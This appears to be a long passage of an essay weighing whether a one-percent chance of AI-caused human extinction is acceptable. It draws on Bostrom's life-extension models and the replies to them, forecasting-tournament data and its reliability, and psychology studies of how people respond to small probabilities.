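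In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

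Even a reader who rejects the 1,400-year figure may find the argument hard to answer at a one-percent risk. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. A one-percent risk would require a gain of only about five months, since 99% of 40.4 years is 40 years. A 1-in-50 chance of 20 extra years would be about enough.

Bostrom then asks whether waiting would be better while researchers make AI safer. In his basic model, if the initial risk is 1%, the best choice is to launch at once unless safety work cuts the risk by more than 90% a year. If it cuts the risk by 99% a year, the best delay is 1.7 months.

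This result relies on a death rate that is much too high. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so 2.5% of people die during every year of delay. On that assumption, waiting a year would lose more lives than accepting a one-percent risk of extinction, even if the delay made AI perfectly safe. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. At the real death rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed about 70% of the one-percent risk. That would still be difficult, but safety researchers might manage it.

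In his more elaborate models, a short pause is often best. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until then and perhaps waiting some months or a few years before deploying it. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the paper under a heading that omits this qualification, "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

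Critics replied within weeks. Jan Kulveit objected that the paper counts years of healthy life and ignores most of what people care about, such as wanting the world not to end. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would trade any chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed while leaving himself room to disown the conclusion. Bostrom told Kulveit that he does not endorse counting only people now alive as a complete view of ethics, but that working out one part of a complicated question is still useful.

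### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this gamble to one in a taxi. You are riding with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström lists three ways in which releasing a powerful AI model differs from the taxi driver's case. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI disaster. The possible benefit and loss are both vastly greater. The taxi driver also asks the passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people his models might endanger. Häggström thinks all three differences are reasons for Altman to be more careful than the driver.

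His point about the difference in stakes is weak. A passenger with 40 years left who accepts a 1% chance of death gives up nearly five months of life on average, which is far too much for a gain of five minutes. With AI, each person still risks one life but might gain years. If a passenger in Häggström's taxi were dying, like Bostrom's patient, and the hospital were across the bridge, jumping might be the right decision.

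The bridge is a better comparison for a single product. Häggström was writing about the release of GPT-5, which was never likely to cure ageing by itself. Companies decide on one model at a time, so the relevant benefit is what the next model adds, which may be modest.

Small risks also add up over many releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that people who accept such a risk once will find reasons to accept it again, until extinction is almost certain. One reader replied that a successful AI could make humanity safe from later ones, in which case the risk would be closer to a one-time gamble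 than a repeated one.

### Who takes the risk and who gains

Unlike a patient considering an operation, most of the people whom AI might kill can't refuse the risk, and they don't all stand to gain equally from AI.

Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence early than people who are young and comfortable. At a one-percent risk, someone with five years left needs AI to add 18 days to their life to break even, while a child with 70 years left needs more than eight months.

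The people deciding how much risk to accept may also differ from everyone else. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones points out that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person and may receive an unusually large share of the profits and glory. He adds that poorer countries might accept more risk than rich ones because extra income is worth more to them. A single risk limit chosen in California could therefore be too high for some people and too low for others.

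Häggström accepts that almost no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto, as patients do in medicine. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understood that risk. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent at all in his paper.

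Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient presumably makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the options. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a surgeon who proves that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. Similarly, an AI company does not get people's permission by showing that its gamble is good for the average person.

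### People not yet born

Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. One critic of the paper imagined earlier generations reasoning the same way and risking extinction for a slim chance of immortality. The point has force even at one percent, because if each of the last hundred generations had taken a one-percent risk of extinction, the chance that anyone would be alive today would be about 37%.

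Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk in Jones's results. If AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk at a γ of 3 falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. With full weight on the future, it falls to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, it rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

Concern for future people could also be a reason to build AI, if AI protected humanity from other dangers. This is Aaronson's main argument for accepting a 2% risk, but it works only if those dangers are large. The superforecasters' 2022 figures imply a roughly 0.6% chance that something other than AI causes extinction by 2100. An AI that eliminated that 0.6% but added a 1% risk of its own would increase the total risk.

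*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching AI with the dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If survival is the only aim, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than other dangers add in that year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, launching at a 3% risk is right only when other dangers add at least about 0.3% a year, or about 20% by 2100. On the superforecasters' figures, they add about 0.008% a year, so waiting a year would be worthwhile even if it only lowered the AI risk from 1% to 0.99%.

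If only people alive today count, that year would have to remove about 70% of the risk. Much of the disagreement over a one-percent chance is about how much weight to give future generations, and better forecasts of AI risk would not settle it. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, by a critic of delay, describes how supporters of delay treat the cost to people alive today as negligible beside the loss of all future generations. Defenders of Bostrom's approach reply that few people live as if they believed this, and that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant descendants. Each side's criticism of the other is probably right, since most people care to some degree about the future of humanity and also want a cure for a parent's Alzheimer's disease.

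### Can delay keep the benefits?

Comparing AI now with no AI ever makes the gamble look better than it is. A patient might reasonably accept a one-percent risk of death in surgery, but not if a safer surgeon were available next month. Jones makes the same qualification, noting that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further.

Houlden tested a six-month pause on an AI that would bring 30% growth, with the pause lowering the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good because it delayed the growth. The losses were around 0.4% of the value of the future, while the largest gain was over 3%. That gain came from assuming that extra wealth kept more of its value and that the future counted for more.

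A real pause might also fail to make AI safer. Bostrom warns that work could move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Computing power could build up during the pause and make progress more sudden afterwards, or a temporary ban could become permanent. These are serious objections to a badly designed pause, and they matter more when the risk is only one percent, because the pause has less danger to remove.

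Some of the benefits may not require taking the risk, including longer life, which is the strongest reason for accepting it. Bostrom concedes that effective anti-ageing treatments might come from specialised AI, or from medicine without AI. He thinks it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years if people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, since most people could then expect to live to see superintelligence.

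### Two verdicts on the same number

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, a participant in an online discussion wrote that a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction would be acceptable for each new GPT model, given the benefits, and guessed that GPT-5 carried about that much risk. Another called this "wild", since it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive. A third didn't dispute the multiplication but thought it settled little, because every choice at the scale of a civilisation affects enormous numbers of lives, and AI might reduce other threats to humanity.

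A 1 in 10,000 chance that a new model causes human extinction amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths, and that many people die worldwide in less than five days. Someone who expects the model to bring the end of most disease even a week closer will think the risk well worth taking, while someone who expects a better writing assistant will see 800,000 deaths in exchange for a product. If the model also lowered the chance of extinction from other causes by 1 in 10,000, the world would gain the writing assistant with no overall increase in extinction risk.

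A hundred such models would carry a total risk of about one percent. Anyone who calls that acceptable has to believe AI will do much more than make people rich, because for a cautious person wealth alone barely justifies the risk. Longer lives could easily justify it, but only if safer systems couldn't provide them. The people exposed to the risk would also have to agree to it, and no process for getting their agreement exists yet.

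The risk is unacceptable if waiting would remove enough of it without doing too much harm. Someone who counts only people alive today and expects AI to end nearly all deaths could justify waiting at most about sixteen months, even if the wait removed the whole one percent. Someone who gives great weight to later generations could accept a delay of decades.

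## How far can the figure itself be trusted?

Nobody has measured the chance that AI will kill everyone in the way that airliner crash rates are measured, yet weighing a one-percent risk against months of delay or trillions of dollars treats the figure as a measurement. The forecasters thought about the question and wrote down a number. Some of them may have meant only that extinction was unlikely but possible, and they might just as readily have written one in a thousand or one in a million.

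### Two percent or one in 30 million

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, at first asking for percentages. The graduates' median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's research director says he first thought he could have skipped the specialists and asked random people on the internet.

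The organisers then went back to the same sample with a list of ten events and their probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). They asked people to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

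The second AI figure, 1 in 30 million, is 600,000 times smaller than the first, 2%. With 8.3 billion people alive, that lowers the expected loss from 166 million lives to about 280. The new question added no information about AI, so most of the respondents can't have had a definite probability in mind either time.

The follow-up changed both the format and the context, and either could have caused the drop. Someone answering in percentages will usually pick a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1. The 1-in-X format has no such minimum, and people mostly see it used for lotteries and lightning. The list of examples may also have pulled answers towards the rare events on it. Karger's team later removed the least likely examples and found that several people chose the lowest probability still on the list, which suggests that the examples caused at least part of the drop. To separate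 the two effects, a researcher could ask for percentages after showing rare events, and for 1-in-X answers after showing common ones such as rolling a five.

The lower answer isn't necessarily the better one. Karger tried the method on Rodriguez, asking her for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. But she could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and nobody can make that kind of comparison for extinction by AI.

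A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to matter less in the tournament because most of the experts had settled views before they arrived and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. The tournament's results give this some support. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was one in a million by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, so they were willing to give very small numbers.

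A critic replied that even a smaller effect could be enormous. If the new format cut the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, their median estimates for 2100 would fall to about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. Those reductions are hypothetical, but when Karger spoke in September 2024, his team had not yet tried the format on either group.

Better evidence has been slow to arrive. Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which people estimate small probabilities that researchers already know. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

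### No base rate and no scorecard

Some critics think better questions would not help, because respondents have nothing to base their answers on. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to thousands of similar drivers. An astronomer can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a huge one occurs, even though nobody has seen one. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these is much help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

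In September 2026, after Hubinger's post, the software engineer Gold made the same complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He contrasted AI researchers with epidemiologists, who had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to go on when they argued about Covid-19. He thinks AI researchers should warn people without attaching a number. A month later, Harford asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He quoted Hinton, who had just called 10% "not unreasonable", as saying that nobody really knows how to make one.

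Without common evidence, the estimates vary widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. The experts' estimates of the risk over the next few years were just as far apart, and titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes answers from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares AI researchers to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Anyone would stop trusting those cardiologists, but the patient might still be ill. Disagreement this wide is a reason to distrust every estimate, including the low ones.

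A forecaster with no data or theory can still appeal to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to challenge this defense. Two forecasters each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the exact probability. The other does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher.

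The figure of a hundred million forecasts overstates the difficulty, because Narayanan and Kapoor give the two forecasters different events, and most of those forecasts are needed to average out luck. If both answer the same questions, they share the same luck, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough. Atanasov's approach is quicker still, since a researcher who already knows how often lightning kills people can compare the answers with that rate directly. So it is possible to find out who handles small probabilities well, but accuracy on lightning deaths may be little guide to accuracy on AI.

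Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters tend to guess too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might guess too low, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

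*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) gives direct evidence of overestimation in more ordinary forecasts, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Events that forecasters gave a 25% chance of happening at a fixed time happened 23.2% of the time, but the rate was only 17.1% for events that could happen at any point before a deadline, as extinction could. The suggested cause is impatience, since a forecaster who expects the event gets credit as soon as it happens, while one who doubts it has to wait for the deadline. Extinction reverses this incentive, because nobody would be left to give or receive the credit. Even if the same bias did apply, correcting for it would lower one percent to about 0.7%, which would change none of the comparisons with safety limits.

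### What researchers worry about without a prompt

Asking about extinction also makes respondents think about it. The AI researchers' median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment came from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some required respondents to assume that people would build AI able to outperform them at every task. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the danger a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

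O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided the problem by asking an open question. Their survey of AI researchers in June and July 2024 received 4,260 usable responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Another 4% wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately.

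O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. It shows that few AI researchers were thinking mainly about extinction in mid-2024, before much of the recent progress. But it is consistent with a median estimate of 5% or 1%. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and is nearly certain that criminals will misuse it, could reasonably name misuse instead. Similarly, most people buy insurance against house fires even though they wouldn't name fire as their greatest worry.

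Low response rates also weaken both surveys. About 14% of those invited answered the AI Impacts survey, and under 8% answered the open one, so nobody knows what most of the people invited think.

### Refusing to give a number

A government that rejects every estimate still has to decide whether to fund safety research, inspect AI companies or leave them alone. Karger argues that people who make such decisions rely on unstated forecasts anyway. When a legislature holds hearings on extinction, its members assume that the risk is large enough to be worth their time. Writing down a number lets others see and dispute that assumption.

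Shulman and Thornley's programme includes $10 billion for AI safety, which on their cautious assumptions would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. An official who turns it down for lack of a trustworthy probability is still making an estimate, which may be correct, that the reduction would be smaller than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that do good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. One reader asked whether policies should also do good if the risk turns out to be high, and pointed out that someone who distrusts all the forecasts can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. That seems right. It is sensible to look for policies that work across a wide range of estimates, but the range has to include the high ones.

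Some people on the other side of the debate also dislike the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, complains that people trade p(doom) figures at parties. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends probabilities for unique events but says that much of their value to policymakers lies in identifying what would come before a catastrophe. Harford describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have saved its strategy.

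Uncertainty about the risk can also be a reason to act. Gowers joined his advisory panel because he did not know how worried to be and thought the stakes were high enough that more people should try to find out.

Another suggestion, from *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), is to report the strength of the evidence along with the estimate. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with only three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. A gambler might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has one. But the visible faces guarantee only one star, so the chance is at least 1/6, and it could be as high as 4/6 if all three hidden faces have stars. Lohn calls the lower number "belief" and the upper one "plausibility".

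Under Lohn's scheme, an expert on AI would divide 100 points among evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. One expert might assign 1 point to catastrophe, 99 to safety and none to ignorance. Another might assign 0.01 to catastrophe, 0.99 to safety and 99 to ignorance. Both would report a probability of one percent, because one percent of each expert's evidence points to catastrophe. But the first has good grounds for thinking that AI is almost certainly safe, while the second has hardly any evidence either way. A newspaper that prints only "one percent" for both leaves out how much evidence is behind the figure, which is what a government most needs to know. Anyone setting a budget would still need a single number, though, because a plausibility of 99% doesn't determine how much to spend.

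### The superforecasters' record

Even if all the estimates are this unreliable, it might be reasonable to trust the lower ones more, since they come from people who have proved they can forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in any of the figures, but they say the superforecasters' estimates deserve more weight than the AI experts'.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than the public. However, the typical member of each group did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends. More importantly for the extinction figures, forecasters' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk, including risk from AI.

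The superforecasters did worse on questions about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
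| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four results are a small sample, and a single surprise about language models could have produced all of them. The superforecasters did not underestimate every new technology, since they expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. But they underestimated AI progress all four times, and by more than the experts did.

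That mistake matters for the extinction figure because the superforecasters' low estimate depended partly on their doubt that very capable AI would arrive soon. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed such AI would arrive by 2070, so being wrong about the speed of AI is a reason to raise their estimate to about 1%. It isn't a reason to adopt Hubinger's 10%, because they could still be right about how well people will control AI.

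There is also some reason to distrust the high estimates. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were. We would expect this if people favored evidence for their own side when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 also fell from 6% to 3% during the four-month tournament. Karger warns against reading much into the change, but it does show that the estimate is imprecise.

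Older long-range forecasts do not settle whom to believe. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. The specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but they did not do better on every subject. The same doubt applies to forecasts by AI models, such as AIRO's. According to *The copier line*, the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, but the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the human scores were two years old. Whoever is right, the test has no questions about extinction with known answers.

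### Ninety percent sure of one in a million

Suppose someone has studied the arguments and is 90% confident that the chance of extinction from AI is only one in a million. She accepts that she may be wrong, and thinks that in that case the chance is one in ten. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0100009,

or almost exactly one percent. The scenario she thinks most likely contributes less than a ten-thousandth of the total. Nearly all of the one percent comes from her doubt.

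The philosopher Toby Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, set out the general form of this reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using colliders as their main example. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the claim that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety argument gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is correct. When that chance is tiny, the overall risk depends almost entirely on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how likely disaster would be if it were. The table holds the two possible risks fixed and varies only the confidence in the lower one.

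| Confidence that the risk is one in a million | Chance that it is one in ten | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0.0001% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |

The objection that nobody understands AI well enough to forecast it weakens a very low estimate of extinction risk more than a high one. If someone certain that the risk is one in a million comes to think there is a 10% chance that it is really one in ten, her estimate rises about 10,000-fold, to 1%. Someone who starts at one in ten and gives the same 10% chance to one in a million lowers her estimate only to 9%.

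Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can give the probability that it is wrong, so the 10% in this example is just another guess. They are right, and the one-in-ten risk if the model is wrong is also a guess. If that risk were one in a thousand, the total would be about 0.01% instead of 1%. The method can also be abused. A possible error in astronomy is no reason to think there is a one-in-ten chance of aliens landing, so anyone who uses the formula has to give a positive reason for the higher number.

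Some informed people do believe that AI poses a substantial risk of extinction. A reader who gives the institute's worried group, at 20%, a 1-in-20 chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the sceptical group's 0.12%, arrives at 1.1%. Getting the overall risk down to 0.01% in the earlier example would take 99.9% confidence in the reassuring view. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025, and it won one, which is a reason not to be that sure of anything about AI.

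A one-percent risk also adds up differently depending on whether it comes from chance or from doubt about how dangerous AI is. If each of 35 new AI models carried an independent one-percent risk, the total risk would be about 30%. Suppose instead that there is a 90% probability that AI is nearly harmless, with a risk of one in a million per model, and a 10% probability that it is dangerous, with a risk of one in ten per model. The first model still carries a one-percent risk, but the total over all 35 is just under 10%, because nearly all the risk depends on AI being dangerous, which has only a 10% probability.

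It would then be very valuable to find out which case is true before releasing any of them. Further research would probably lower the estimate, as new observations did for the asteroid 2024 YR4, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it would reveal a risk ten times the estimate.

AI researchers may not get a clear answer soon. Karger's team asked the sceptical and worried groups which developments by 2030 would change their minds. Learning the answer to the best single question would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups' estimates by only about one percentage point. The sceptics' estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they put the chance of that finding at about 1%.

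## Why does one percent sound small?

People react to a figure like one percent before they ask where it came from. For about half a century, psychologists and economists have studied how people respond to small chances of large losses, and several of their experiments used a chance of exactly 1%. The participants stood to lose a few dollars, an imaginary house or an imaginary moment of comfort, so the results may not apply to extinction. But they suggest that a one percent chance can leave some people indifferent and badly frighten others.

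### A one-percent chance of an electric shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people judge a risk partly by the feelings its outcome arouses. When those feelings are strong, a rise from no chance to a small chance should matter a great deal, and a further rise to a large chance should matter much less. In one of their experiments, some participants imagined taking part in a study that might give them a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", while others imagined a study that might cost them $20. Each said how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

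In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) reports median offers of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the median offers were $7 to avoid a 1% chance and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of it should be worth about ten cents, so these participants offered some seventy times too much. The people who might lose money also overpaid, but only fivefold.

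Sunstein, a law professor, calls this probability neglect, meaning that people react to how bad an outcome is and give little weight to how likely it is. He uses it to explain why people avoid flying after a crash even while admitting that the risk is tiny, and why governments sometimes regulate remote dangers at great expense. He also describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a possible shock. Their bodily reactions varied with the stated strength of the shock but not with its stated probability.

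Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker support. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and half the students read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". With the plain wording, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer from $71 to $194. With the gruesome wording, it raised the offer from $133 to $241, a smaller proportional increase, as he had predicted. But there were only about twenty students in each group, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

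In a later study, *A shocking experiment* (2007), participants chose repeatedly between lotteries in which the bad outcome was a real electric shock. Their choices implied much the same weighting of probabilities as earlier researchers had found for losses of money. Both results may be right, because people choosing between two lotteries can compare their probabilities, while people putting a price on a single risk have no second probability to compare and think only about the shock.

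Probability neglect on its own would make one percent sound large. It would lead anyone who vividly pictures AI killing everyone they know to find a 1% chance of it nearly as alarming as a 99% chance. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser expect this neglect to cause overreaction, such as driving when flying would be safer or keeping children at home on Halloween for fear of razor blades in the sweets.

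The prediction changes when a danger arouses little feeling. Sunstein describes experiments that compared nuclear waste radiation, which tends to make people angry, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses but mostly doesn't anger them. When the stated risks were identical, people found the nuclear waste much more threatening and were readier to act against it. This difference in response was nearly as large as the one produced by a 4,000-fold difference in risk. People also tend to overlook the risks of things they like, and Sunstein's examples include alcohol, cigarettes and herbal cures. Probability neglect can therefore explain a calm reaction to one percent only among people who feel little about the idea of extinction by AI.

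### Paying nothing or far too much

One percent may also sound small because some people round it down to zero. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities ranging from 90% down to 1%. The average bid stayed close to the expected loss until the probability reached 1%. The bids then split into two clusters, with some people offering nothing and others offering much more than the four cents the insurance was worth.

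McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%. The split appeared again and lasted through all 50 rounds. A 1% chance per round adds up to a 39% chance of at least one loss in 50 rounds, so anyone who bid nothing every time was taking a considerable risk.

One explanation is that people ignore any probability below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) suggested this after a series of laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. It also considered another explanation, that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, which would make people prefer risking a large loss to paying a small premium. The threshold explanation fits the later insurance bids better, because many people bid nothing, whereas people who preferred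 the risk would bid less than the insurance was worth but still bid something.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found a similar split with large sums of money and very small probabilities. When the probability was vague rather than exact, fewer people refused to pay anything, and those willing to pay offered more. People's worry explained their offers much better than their estimates of how likely the loss was, and making the vague risk a thousand times larger had almost no effect.

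People behave in similar ways outside the laboratory. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, cite an official estimate that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, had flood insurance. Some of the others may have found it too expensive, so this is weaker evidence than the bids. Companies can make the same mistake. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012), chemical firms had until then thought such an accident so unlikely that they ignored it.

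Rounding a small risk down to zero is often sensible for one person. Sunstein points out that an individual may do best to ignore a 1-in-500,000 risk, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people should not, because the same risk would kill about 400 of them. One percent is 5,000 times larger than that risk, yet some of the bidders still rounded it down to zero.

### Small numbers with nothing to compare them to

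Even people who take a small probability seriously may not be able to tell it from a much smaller one. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people figures for the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Sunstein reports that people would pay the same average insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The average premium was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000.

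Each participant saw only one of those risks. Most educated people know that 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in a million when they see the two together, but few know whether 1 in 100,000 is a high risk for a chemical plant. Kunreuther and colleagues tried adding comparisons, such as the risk of dying in a car accident, and concluded that people need fairly detailed comparisons of this kind to judge how safe a plant is.

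Even when people see two risks side by side, they often underreact to the difference. In one study of road injuries that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries. In another, more than 40% of respondents offered the same amount even when the risk of death changed greatly.

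When a risk is small, the amount a consistent person would pay to avoid it should rise roughly in proportion to its probability. The table shows how much that amount rose in the experiments on shocks, arsenic, chemical accidents and vague risks.

| What people would pay to avoid | Increase in probability | Increase in payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A $20 loss (Rottenstreich and Hsee) | 99-fold | 18-fold |
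| An electric shock (Rottenstreich and Hsee) | 99-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Cancer from arsenic, plain wording (Sunstein) | 10-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Cancer from arsenic, gruesome wording (Sunstein) | 10-fold | 1.8-fold |
| A chemical accident (Kunreuther and colleagues) | 100-fold | None |
| A large loss of vague probability (Schade and colleagues) | 1,000-fold | Almost none |

These results help explain why comparisons with safety rules surprise people. One percent is 10,000 times the lifetime cancer risk that American regulators usually ignore, but someone who hears either number alone may just think it is small.

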